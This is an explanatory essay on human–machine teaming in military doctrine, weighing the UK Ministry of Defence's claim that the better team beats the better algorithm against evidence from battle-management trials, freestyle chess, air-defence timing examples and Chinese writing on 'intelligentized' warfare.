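# Human–machine teaming in military doctrine, and whether it matters more than better algorithms

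## What armed forces mean by human–machine teaming

Armed forces use the term human–machine teaming for arrangements in which people share a military task with artificial intelligence (AI) software or robots, so that together they fight better than they would apart. In *Human-Machine Teaming* (May 2018), the UK Ministry of Defence also concluded that the side whose people and machines work best together is more likely to gain the advantage than the side that owns the newest algorithm. Whether this is true matters to anyone dividing a defence budget between software and the training, staff and procedures around it.

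In a September 2025 experiment at an unclassified US Air Force site in Las Vegas, American, Canadian and British battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre, fought a simulated war with the help of software. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports an example from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work. A bomber can reach its target by several routes. Each has its own risks and needs different help from tankers, reconnaissance, cyber units and the forces that suppress air defences. The software works through the combinations and gives the battle manager several courses of action, the military term for plans offered to a commander as options. She chooses one, changes it or rejects it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, rated some of the drafts as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Software that finds targets, ranks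 options or drafts plans for a person who decides is called a decision-support system.

The lexicon at the back of the British paper has seven entries, including "automated system" and "autonomous system", but does not define human–machine teaming, the paper's own title. The closest the paper comes to a definition is in the foreword and, more fully, at the start of the fourth chapter, where the ministry describes human–machine teams as the effective integration of humans, AI and robotics into warfighting systems that outperform an opponent. This definition makes success a requirement, so a clumsy pairing of officer and software would not qualify, and teaming would work by definition. A human–machine team can be defined more neutrally as one or more people and one or more AI or robotic systems that share a task, each doing part of it.

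### Three kinds of team

The teaming shown in Las Vegas was decision support in a headquarters, where a person and software both handle information to produce a decision. The ministry expected software agents to filter, combine and classify the data that reaches a staff, and headquarters to shrink as a result. It separately warned that automated cyber attacks will come faster than human-controlled defences can respond, so defenders will need AI too.

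Crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles can also work with uncrewed ones on a shared physical task, where much depends on who controls which machine at any moment. The ministry imagined a watchkeeper in an operations room who has no authority to fly a complex aircraft but may, with permission, briefly take over its camera and point the pilot towards a target. It wanted many operators to share a pool of machines, because a drone that only one person can control is useless to the team whenever that person is in the wrong place.

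When one operator directs many robots, attention limits how many they can manage. In trials in 2016, the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the company QinetiQ found that operators could handle up to four or five systems at once, provided that none of them needed concentration. Operators could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but when they flew one drone through difficult terrain under threat, they ignored their other machines, whether they meant to or not. Operators can control far more aircraft when a swarm appears on the screen as a single object, and the ministry cites trials in which they controlled 80 or more this way. Reliability matters more as the ratio of machines to people rises, because an operator who distrusts the automation has to spend effort watching it.

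A finding about one of these arrangements may not apply to another, because an officer with a minute to compare three plans can fail in quite different ways from an operator who is controlling five drones and has lost track of one.

### Collaboration or teaming

Some analysts use "teaming" for only part of this field. *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American non-profit, distinguishes human–machine collaboration from human–machine teaming. In the guide, collaboration mainly concerns cognitive tasks and decisions, while teaming concerns a wider range of complex tasks in physical space. The most advanced applications, according to the guide, will contain elements of both.

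Kaushal and colleagues also give a test for teaming, which is that a feedback loop between person and machine must change the behaviour of both. For example, an operator sends a drone into defended airspace with rules of engagement that limit what it does. The drone then classifies targets without direct intervention, and its classifications change what the operator does next. An artillery piece fails the test because the gunner can predict what it will do, and it produces no information or behaviour of its own that the gunner must allow for. Full autonomy also fails because, in their account, people then only design and start the system.

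The test and the distinction do not always agree. In Las Vegas the commander's intent shaped the software's drafts and the drafts shaped the battle manager's choice, which looks like a feedback loop, but the work was cognitive and so counts as collaboration. Official usage ignores the distinction. The US Air Force named its series the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the July 2025 round, crews had to match a weapon to a target that someone had already identified, and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* also presents this as human–machine teaming. The British paper likewise uses one label for headquarters, cyber operations and platforms. Comparing official texts therefore requires checking what the person and the machine each do.

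### In, on and out of the loop

Another group of terms concerns who may decide to use force. The usual reference is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which dates from 2012 and which the department updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches its categories to the common phrases:

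- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles belong here, because a person chooses the target even though the missile then guides itself.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can select and engage targets itself, while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement.
- Human out of the loop: once someone has activated the weapon, it selects and engages targets with no further intervention.

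Reports of out-of-the-loop attacks have come from Ukraine, but the evidence so far is thin. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a June 2026 claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten drones without a communications link had used onboard AI to identify and attack targets.

These phrases describe authority, not how well the machine or the person performs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not how advanced the weapon is. A missile is an "in the loop" weapon if a person picks the target, whether its seeker is poor or excellent. The UK Ministry of Defence observed that even a landmine can meet the informal criteria for autonomy, since it reacts to the outside world and needs no supervision.

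The person's contribution can vary just as widely. An operator is in the loop whether she approves every target within seconds or checks each one against other intelligence. If she approves them that quickly, she may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The software may also leave her little to judge. The ministry warned that if it filters the information until only one option looks rational, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision". The American directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon.

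People also cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. One point in dispute is the directive's scope. The 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out planning software of the Las Vegas kind, even where a draft plan settles which target a crew strikes. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS wants to close that gap by treating the software kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system itself.

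### How to tell whether a team works

Algorithm sophistication is how well the machine's software performs when judged alone, based on its accuracy, speed, range of tasks and ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Team effectiveness is how well people and machine perform the task together, judged by the result.

News reports can easily confuse human–machine teaming with algorithm sophistication. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) described the September trial as a contest in which the best of the software beat military professionals on speed and errors. That comparison measures how sophisticated the algorithms are, not how well a battle manager plans with the software's drafts in front of her.

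Team effectiveness in turn needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison changes the verdict. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of experiments mostly from civilian life, separates two. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the team does better than the person alone and also better than the machine alone. (The British paper uses "augment" differently, for an early phase in which machines add modestly to existing forces.)

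An invented example shows how a team can have augmentation without synergy. An analyst looks at 100 aerial images and decides whether each contains a military vehicle. Alone, she is right on 70. The software alone is right on 90. Working together, she sees the software's answer and may overrule it, which she does 15 times. In 5 of those cases the software was wrong and she corrects it. In the other 10 it was right and she spoils a good answer. The team's score is

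90 + 5 − 10 = 85.

The team beats the analyst by 15 images, which is augmentation, but falls 5 short of the software, so there is no synergy. When the machine performs better alone than the person does, the team achieves synergy only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces.

Most studies do not test the machine alone, so they cannot detect this shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 measurements of people working with generative AI, and only 171 of them included a score for the AI alone. On average they found augmentation (people did better with AI than without it) but no synergy (the combination did not outperform the better of the two working alone).

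Defence writers differ in what they promise from human–machine teaming. Kaushal and colleagues claim that synergy is possible, meaning that teams combining human and machine strengths can outperform either alone. The UK Ministry of Defence set a different standard, outperforming the opponent, which a force could meet without synergy if the enemy's teams were worse. If a team lacks synergy, the force may still want to keep a person in it to answer for the risk, even at some loss of accuracy.

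### Doctrine, concepts, strategy and policy

Most official texts on human–machine teaming are not doctrine, though people often speak of teaming "in doctrine". Doctrine is authoritative guidance on how a force fights now. The British Army's *Land Operations*, for example, advises that a commander should have no more than five subordinate groupings. A concept is an official proposal for how a force might fight later. The 2018 British paper is a joint concept note that looks ahead to 2035, and its stated purpose is to guide force development and help frame strategy and policy. Its reasoning applies to narrow AI, meaning AI for specific tasks, and the ministry stated that its assumptions would lapse if machines came to match the human brain in everything it can do.

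Strategy sets goals and matches them to resources. Policy, such as Directive 3000.09, states what an organisation's members must, may and must not do.

A document's authority matters as well as its type. In 2021 the Pentagon circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, later questioned officials on ten AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the memo is "not a department instruction". A sentence about teaming in a concept note or memo is evidence of what officials thought or wanted, but only weak evidence of what units do.

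### The question

Taken literally, the claim that the most effective team wins is hard to deny, because a team's effectiveness already includes whatever its software contributes. The claim is meaningful only as a question about whether a force with a fixed budget of money and time gains more from better software or from working better with the software it has. Better software scores higher when judged alone, while better joint work improves the team's result without changing that score, through measures such as training, a clearer display, a different division of tasks or fewer drones per operator.

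The image analyst's case shows that either better software or better teaming can matter more. Suppose her force buys software that is right on 95 images instead of 90, and she still corrects half of its errors and overturns one in nine of its right answers. The team's score rises from 85 to about 87. If the force instead keeps the old software and trains her until she spoils only 2 good answers rather than 10, the score rises to 93, and the team now has synergy. But an analyst who accepts every answer the software gives starts at 90. Better software adds the full 5 points to her score, while training helps only to the extent that it teaches her to find the software's remaining errors.

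## The argument that the better team beats the better algorithm

The UK Ministry of Defence devoted one sentence of its concept note, published on 18 May 2018, to the claim that teams matter more than algorithms. At the end of paragraph 3.13, it wrote that advantage would "not automatically" go to the force with the newest or most expensive algorithm, but would "more likely" go to the one with the most effective human–machine team. The ministry was therefore describing a probability, and it left room for cases in which the algorithm decides the outcome. It also compared teams with the newest or most expensive algorithms, which can be untested or poor, rather than with the best ones.

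The ministry did not keep these hedges throughout. The summary at the end of the same chapter repeats the sentence without "more likely", and the note's closing list of the deductions "judged most critical" omits it. An epigraph at the front, from *Robotics on the Battlefield* by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, makes the bolder claim that the winner of the robotics revolution will be the one "who figures out how to best use" the technology, rather than the first to develop it or even the owner of the best technology.

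The sentence comes from paragraph 3.13, which is about fast tactical fighting where both sides have robotic systems that make decisions in quick succession. The ministry wanted people there to notice when the machines' interactions drift from what their commanders want, and to step in when events go beyond what a machine can handle.

### The steps of the argument

The ministry gave its reasons in different chapters and never assembled them. With the links that a supporter has to add, they make this argument:

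1. Machines fail abruptly in conditions that differ from those they were built or trained for.
2. People judge context better, so a force needs them to prevent or repair such failures.
3. Commercial algorithms spread quickly, so a lead in them is short.
4. Skill in using algorithms is harder to copy, so a lead in skill lasts longer.

If all four hold, the lasting difference between two modern forces is how well their people work with their machines.

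The ministry's fullest argument was about abrupt failure. An automated system that reaches its limits tends either to fail outright or to hand the problem, at the moment of greatest stress, to a person who has not been following it. The ministry cited American lessons from accidents with automated air defences, and its own laboratory's work on varying how much control a machine has. It also described how an opponent can cause such failures. In one demonstration, researchers changed a photograph's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, and image software that had labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Other experimenters made self-driving cars misread road signs by putting stickers on them. An enemy has good reason to look for such tricks, so failures that are rare in civilian use may be common in war.

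The ministry's rule of thumb on context is that the more clearly people can state a task's rules, measures of success and recognisable features, the more likely a machine can take it over. Accounting, for example, is easier to automate than waiting on tables. As a military example of a task that is hard to automate, the ministry describes a soldier attacking through a city who sees a child holding a gun and must judge whether the child is a combatant or has just picked the gun up. Machines trained for one task have few other skills to draw on in a new situation, whereas people can improvise from related skills, and even poor improvisation usually works better than failing completely.

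Intelligence analysts also need context. In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022), most of them serving American officers, imagine software that reads hundreds of refinery maintenance bulletins and thousands of cargo manifests. It finds that a hostile country's oil companies plan to close refineries at the same time and that the country's tankers are loading late, and it reports that the country is preparing for economic blackmail. An analyst can judge this warning only if she knows which delays the software counted, how unusual they are and whether politics or the weather might explain them.

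The ministry wrote about teams, rather than just keeping people involved, because people do not supply good judgement merely by being present. They struggle to stay attentive when monitoring a screen, and their skills fade without practice. The ministry warned that automating whatever can be automated and leaving people the rest produces systems that are cheap but less resilient. It wanted displays that give operators something to search for, controls that let them hand routine work to the machine and take it back, and frequent group training against opponents who think. Two forces with the same software could differ widely on all of these.

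The ministry also argued that algorithms would spread. Phones, quadcopters and self-driving cars would make navigation and image recognition cheap for minor armed groups as well as for states. Because copying software costs almost nothing, the ministry expected a black market in stolen AI to shorten any state's or company's technological lead. It used these points to explain the economics of war and the danger of cyber attacks, not to support paragraph 3.13. It also expected the richest actors to keep the most capable systems to themselves. The spread of algorithms therefore supports the claim about teams only where widely available software is good enough for the job.

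The ministry does not claim that skill is harder to copy than software. The best support for that claim in Phillips-Levine and colleagues is the history of a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled the aircraft up for no reason, and many pilots switched the system off, even after it had become reliable. Most missions flew with it on only after several policy orders and changes of personnel. A rival that stole the software would still have faced years of reluctance from its pilots. But newer pilots trust the system readily, and Phillips-Levine and colleagues conclude that crews need less training in a machine's behaviour once it has proved reliable. If so, better software can remove both the need for the skill and the advantage it gives.

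### Two amateurs and three computers

The best-known evidence that process can beat both talent and computing power comes from chess, and the ministry opened its chapter on teaming with this example. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he promoted a form of chess in which people and computers play as partners. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, with a $10,000 prize for the winner, in which entrants could use any help they liked, including computers, databases, friends and grandmasters.

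About 50 teams from twenty countries played in the qualifier, and titled players and prominent computer teams joined for the main event. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that some expected Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, to reach the final because of its hardware. Two versions of Hydra entered, with 16 and 32 processors, and neither reached the quarter-finals. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and a seventh was a chess engine (a program that calculates moves) running alone. The eighth, an unknown team called ZackS, had won both the qualifier and the main event by a full point. Spectators guessed that Kasparov was behind the team.

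In the final, ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and his own computers, by 2.5 points to 1.5. ZackS then turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398 and reports that some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points higher. Cramton and Stephen had used three ordinary computers, one borrowed from Cramton's father.

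Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked candidate moves, usually three at most, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each of them explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate particular kinds of position. They also tried to see past the "horizon effect", in which an engine misses what lies just beyond the depth where it stops calculating.

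Only one of the four games in the final had a winner. Stephen had prepared its opening over hundreds of practice games, so the two amateurs reached move 16 with more time on the clock than they had started with. At move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the amateurs moved their queen instead, because Dobrov would then have to displace his own queen before advancing his central pawns.

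Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a machine and a better process had outdone a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. "Weak" is misleading, because although Cramton and Stephen were weak at unaided chess, they were experts on engines, databases and their chosen openings. Phillips-Levine and colleagues rightly stress that Kasparov's weak human was not untrained.

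The tournament is also weak evidence for this conclusion, which some now call a law. A single game decided the final. Before the final, with six titled players among the last eight, ChessBase had taken the more conventional view that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. The amateurs' advantage also did not last. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* credits the next title to a team that ran Hydra's hardware. In the qualifying event for the sixth tournament, in June 2007, ZackS finished 54th out of 112, according to the results table in Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Rivals may have learned the same methods, or better engines may have made the methods less useful. Either explanation would count against the claim that skill is hard to copy and gives a lasting lead.

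### What defence writers took from chess

Phillips-Levine and colleagues drew on Kasparov's conclusion to predict that "the force that most successfully employs novel algorithms to augment human decision-making" will win future wars, rather than the one with the most computing power, the best chips or the best tactical training. Kasparov endorsed the prediction on Twitter with the word "Bingo". Their recommendations all concern people: entrance tests should measure whether recruits can interpret data and follow machine logic, officers should study AI as part of their professional education, and the armed forces should remove operators who keep overriding an AI system without cause.

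Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary who championed the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy, drew a different lesson at a webinar quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Human-machine teaming and the future of Great Power Competition*. He said Americans count on having more experienced people than China, but Kasparov's finding suggests that less experienced people with better processes would beat them. He added that "in this case, processes are algorithms throughout the force."

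Reading "process" as "algorithms" reverses the lesson. Kasparov meant the skill with which two people questioned their engines. Those engines ran on modest computers, while Hydra, which had special hardware, was eliminated early. If "process" means algorithms, then better software made up for weaker people, and the story supports buying better software. Both sides of the argument can cite the chess result only because the word "process" is so vague.

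### When the engines outgrew their partners

Chess engines kept improving after 2005. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, finished first in the June 2007 qualifying event, unbeaten in eight games. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines playing alone, and no grandmaster qualified. Nickel reports that people still won the final three weeks later. The winning team was Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, a specialist in the French Defence, and the unaided engine came sixth. Vasik Rajlich had written Rybka, so he was not a weak human partner.

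The computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured the gap more carefully in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, and in his results the teams' lead over engines depended on the measure, even in the teams' best years. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, to check the moves in 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 and in nearly as many by engines alone from the same years. Human–computer teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best, but just under half the top places when ranked by the average size of their errors.

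A human-led team won again in 2014, in a two-month online event for 30 players. Nickel (2014), in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, describes the winner, Anson Williams of England, as close to a veteran of such contests. The win does not show how much Williams and his helpers added to their engines, but it counts against any claim that people had become useless by then.

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, gives the clearest recent evidence. According to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with a score of +12, three points ahead of the field. The final of the 33rd championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the players died. Ten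 players shared the title. By November 2025, readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) were debating a scoring system that gives more points to the player with more material in a drawn game.

These draws show that expert players with engines could no longer beat one another, but not that people make an engine worse. Chess may well be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case neither a person nor a better engine can improve the result.

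Software has even taken over the part of the work that Cramton and Stephen did best. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) says that the human partner's main job was to choose between programs when they gave conflicting advice. For years the engines were too strong for this to be worthwhile. Choosing between them is useful again because leading engines now work on quite different principles, but a program now does it.

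*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that human–computer teams had led in chess for barely a decade, and in Go for a year at most. He thought it irresponsible to have presented such teams as a stable future for human work, since engines were obviously going to keep improving. "Barely a decade" is a slight underestimate if the 2014 title counts, and the evidence does not show exactly when teams lost their lead. It does show that a better process helped a great deal in 2005 but added no wins by the early 2020s. The ministry could have foreseen this, since it noted in a footnote to its own chapter on teaming that AlphaZero, a program that learned only by playing against itself, had reached the highest level of chess in four hours.

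The usual reply is that chess is a poor guide to war. Acquisition Talk concedes that AI now outperforms human–machine teams at chess, but argues that chess is extremely constrained while war is open-ended. A commenter on avturchin's post made much the same point about games in which players have limited options and can see everything. Branwen answered that, if so, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have drawn general lessons from chess when teams still had the advantage.

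Branwen is right about the evidence, but it does not settle the question about war. Chess has fixed rules, a clear measure of success and no hidden pieces. Under the ministry's rule of thumb, machines should therefore take over chess completely, but not operations in a city full of civilians. Anyone who argues that war is less bounded than chess must also give up the 2005 tournament as evidence about war. The case for teams then rests on direct evidence that machines fail in unfamiliar conditions and that people catch the failures. Chess also shows that a team's advantage can be real but temporary, and it will probably end soonest in the military tasks that most resemble a game.

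### The ministry's case for the better algorithm

Other parts of the concept note support the opposite view, that better algorithms matter more. In paragraph 1.8, the ministry stated that actors who acquire the best AI will have a significant advantage over those with less capable systems, and that in the most extreme case this advantage could be permanent. In paragraph 3.17, four paragraphs after the sentence about teams, it expected small networks of high-quality AI to be able to defeat massed forces that rely on "older, or inferior, AI".

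The ministry does not strictly contradict itself, because an advantage can be significant without deciding the outcome, and "not automatically" means no more than that. But its advice is still unclear, because the officer does not know which advantage is larger.

A better answer is in the opening of paragraph 3.13, which discusses machines fighting "a similarly equipped adversary". If both sides have comparable software, neither can win through software alone, and the remaining difference between them is the quality of their teams. Paragraphs 1.8 and 3.17 are about opponents whose software is unequal. The ministry can then consistently hold that a wide gap in AI decides the contest and that the better team probably wins when the gap is narrow. This reading fits the text well, though the ministry never stated it or indicated how wide the gap would have to be.

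Read this way, the claim is narrower than the chapter summary or Scharre's epigraph. It also depends heavily on the spread of algorithms, because opponents will usually be similarly equipped only if no one can keep a lead for long. The ministry's forecasts conflict on this point. It expected theft to shorten every lead, but it also quoted the analysts Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, who imagined a country using its AI to invent each new generation of AI first and never being caught.

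Whether the better team or the better algorithm matters more might also depend on the type of fighting. The ministry expected machines to dominate simple areas that contain only combatants, and people to remain essential in close fighting inside buildings. The better algorithm might then decide a battle in the open ocean, and the better team a battle in a city. But the ministry's sentence about teams appears in a passage on rapid exchanges between machines, where people have the least time to contribute. Phillips-Levine and colleagues say that in missile defence or air combat the operator may have to trust the system and leave it alone. They see more need for a knowledgeable human partner in intelligence analysis, where there is time to question the output. Their division is easier to defend than the ministry's, but it means the claim about teams no longer covers the rapid fighting for which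 the ministry made it.

### Narrow AI and the limits of the claim

The ministry limited its conclusions to narrow AI and to the years up to 2035. According to a footnote, developers can modify narrow AI for tasks beyond its original one, whereas artificial general intelligence is a machine that can apply its intelligence to any problem without modification. The ministry wrote that its assumptions and deductions would no longer be valid "when, or if, we approach" the era of such machines. So the claim about teams could stop holding before general intelligence arrives, and the ministry did not say how to tell when that era is approaching.

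The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 do not fit either definition well. A single model can draft a plan, write software, summarise reports and describe a photograph when instructed in ordinary language, without anyone building a separate version for each task, so it is not narrow AI in the ministry's sense. It also cannot match the human brain at every task. A model that works with text and images does not climb ladders or move debris in a damaged building, which the ministry counted among the things soldiers do almost by instinct.

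The ministry treated its condition as either met or unmet, but the reasons behind the claim can weaken one at a time, and in some tasks before others. One of those reasons is abrupt failure, which the ministry blamed partly on training data that covered only the task at hand. A model trained on far broader material should encounter fewer wholly new situations, but its failures may be harder to spot, because a fluent and mistaken plan gives a staff officer less warning than a system that stops working. She would need to know the subject well enough to check the plan, whereas an operator whose autopilot disengages mainly needs to be alert.

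The human advantage in judging context looks more vulnerable to general-purpose models. When staff can put the context into words, such as the political background to a refinery closure, they can give it to a model along with the data, but the soldier who sees the armed child has no time to describe the scene. If these models weaken the case for teams, they will probably do so first in headquarters and intelligence work, where Phillips-Levine and colleagues thought a knowledgeable partner mattered most.

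General-purpose models could also change which skills are worth having. Cramton and Stephen won partly because they knew how particular engines tended to play. An officer who can question a model in plain English needs less knowledge of that kind, and software may eventually choose between models for her, as it now chooses between chess engines. She would still need to know what the commander wants and when a plan would not achieve it.

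## The argument that the better algorithm decides

People who expect the better algorithm to decide future wars point out that an officer takes time to question a machine's plan. When both sides' machines can sense, calculate and shoot within seconds, the human decision is usually the slowest part of an engagement. A side whose software is good enough to act without approval will then shoot first, however well the other side's people work with their machines.

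Palmer, a US Air Force lieutenant, applies this reasoning to air defence in *Accelerating Decision-Making Through Human-Machine Teaming*. The essay won an Air Force doctrine competition in 2024 but has no official standing. He judges a force by how quickly it completes the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). He writes that people will be "the limiting factor" as long as they make the decisions, so the Air Force should reduce their role whenever possible.

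In Palmer's example, a radar picks up a suspect drone. Someone with the authority must identify it, someone must commit an aircraft or battery against it, and someone must permit the shot. This works for one drone, but an enemy can send many at once to different parts of the theatre, and the decisions queue. Dividing the theatre among regional commanders helps until each has too many drones to handle, and delegating further only moves the queue to the next person down. Palmer therefore wants doctrine to let a commander hand engagements to a machine, keep a veto, and change that arrangement at any time. He would keep people in the loop for strategic attacks, covert operations and high-value targets, and wherever the rules of engagement are restrictive.

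Palmer closes with the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, which he treats as essentially the same problem. The comparison fits his case poorly, because the two amateurs won by questioning their engines closely, while his commander gains time by questioning the machine less.

### One engagement, second by second

Palmer gives no times, so the ones here are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose a ship is defending itself against a missile. The radar finds and tracks the missile, the software identifies it and recommends a shot, an officer approves, and the launcher fires. The officer always takes 15 seconds to approve. In the last column, the captain has set the system to fire without her approval.

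| Step | Slow software | Fast software | Fast software, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Machine recommendation | 20 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Human approval | 15 s | 15 s | none |
| Firing | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Total | 50 s | 25 s | 10 s |
| Human share of the total | 30% | 60% | 0% |

The officer's share of the engagement time doubles with the faster software, although she is no slower than before. Making the software even faster would now save little time. Cutting sensing and recommendation to zero would save 5 seconds, leaving an engagement of 20 seconds, whereas removing the officer's approval would save 15.

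If the missile flies at 800 metres per second and the radar first sees it 25 kilometres away, the ship has 31 seconds. With slow software it never fires. With fast software it fires once, and without the approval it fires three times. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, and leaving aside its flight time, the ship stops the missile 70% of the time with one shot. With three shots the chance is

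1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%.

Two ships with the same radar, interceptors and software would differ this much because of one human step.

The same step makes almost no difference against a slow target. A drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears 5 kilometres away takes 100 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for four approved shots. But if ten drones come together, as in Palmer's example, an officer who spends 15 seconds on each can approve shots at only six before they arrive. She could instead approve one engagement covering all ten, as operators do with a swarm shown as a single object. Palmer dislikes blanket permission because it takes the commander out of the loop altogether. However, changing what the officer decides may save as much time as removing her.

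His own remedy, the veto, can come too late, a problem he partly concedes when he writes that it can be hard to determine how or when a person can step in. In the last column of the table, five seconds pass between the recommendation and the shot. If the officer still needs 15 seconds to decide, her veto comes 10 seconds too late.

Speed alone is a reason to remove people from firing decisions, not to buy better algorithms. If two navies had identical software, the one more willing to let it fire without approval would be faster. Better software matters because it makes fewer mistakes, and without an officer to approve each shot, any airliner it misidentifies as a missile becomes a target. The navy whose software makes the fewest such mistakes can drop the most approvals, so greater accuracy also makes it faster. A rival with worse software must either keep its officers and respond more slowly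 or remove them and fire at more wrong targets.

### Li Minghai's "algorithms competition"

Chinese military authors have made the fullest case that the better algorithm decides who wins, in their writing on intelligentized warfare, the Chinese military's term for a stage of warfare in which AI is central. This stage would follow "informatized" warfare, in which the side with better information and networks wins. Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published two articles on the subject in early 2019. In the translation that The Washington Times (2019) used, he wrote that the emphasis in war was moving from "systems confrontation", in which each side tries to paralyse the other's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons, to "algorithms competition", in which each tries to out-calculate the other. Li expected the side with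 the better algorithms to predict how a battle would develop, pick the best way to fight it and win before it began.

China Brief's *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (2019) translates Li's term as "algorithm game" and traces it to the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory, a field that combines computer science with the study of strategic choice. Li also foresaw a "digital staff" and decisions made by AI instead of human brains. His ideas appeal to an older ambition in Chinese strategy called "war control", which means raising or lowering the intensity of a war precisely enough to achieve a political aim without, for example, endangering national survival. To do this, a commander has to know how the enemy will react. Li's algorithms might be able to predict this reliably, which no human commander can do.

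Other Chinese authors argue from speed. A contributor to PLA Daily (2021), the PLA's official newspaper, put the OODA loop at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the contributor wrote, drones that could both find and strike a target had made the loop almost instantaneous. The contributor argued that decisions based only on a commander's experience would now be too slow.

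The sequence supports the argument less than it appears to. It compares wars with very different targets and forces, and its last step came from putting the camera and the weapon on one aircraft. That removed the delay of passing a target from one unit to another, but did not require removing the person who decided to fire. Modern forces may have saved much of their time by removing similar delays.

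A February 2020 article in PLA Daily went further in its wording, describing informatized warfare as war with the human in the loop and intelligentized warfare as war with "data in the loop", in which the first contest is over control of data. But it reduced people to assistants only in cleaning data, searching for information and recognising patterns, not in deciding whom to attack.

A force that relies on prediction also gives its enemy something to attack. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, reports that Chinese authors expect armed forces to corrupt one another's data and algorithms and to deny one another computing power. *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, 張's article in a Taiwanese naval journal on changes in Chinese wargaming, describes PLA decision systems called "War Skull" and "Prophet" that can infer where hidden forces are. That ability threatens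 Taiwan's plan to preserve its forces by concealing them, so the article recommends contaminating the systems' data, using decoys, and giving Taiwanese commanders AI aids of their own. If such deception works, a force could have the better algorithm and still make less accurate predictions than its enemy.

### Opinion and official doctrine

Li's rank and post give his articles some weight, but they are one officer's views. China Brief identified no official doctrinal publication that had taken them up by 2019, and it called both the algorithm game and war control theoretical. PLA Daily's military forum pages also print debate, including articles that contradict one another.

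The official texts are more cautious. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described war as evolving towards informatized warfare, with intelligentized warfare "on the horizon". Puranen and Kukkola (2025) report in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* that China's current military strategic guidelines still define the form of war as informatized, and that China, unlike Russia, has published no strategic document devoted to military AI. Chinese planners may have gone further in secret documents.

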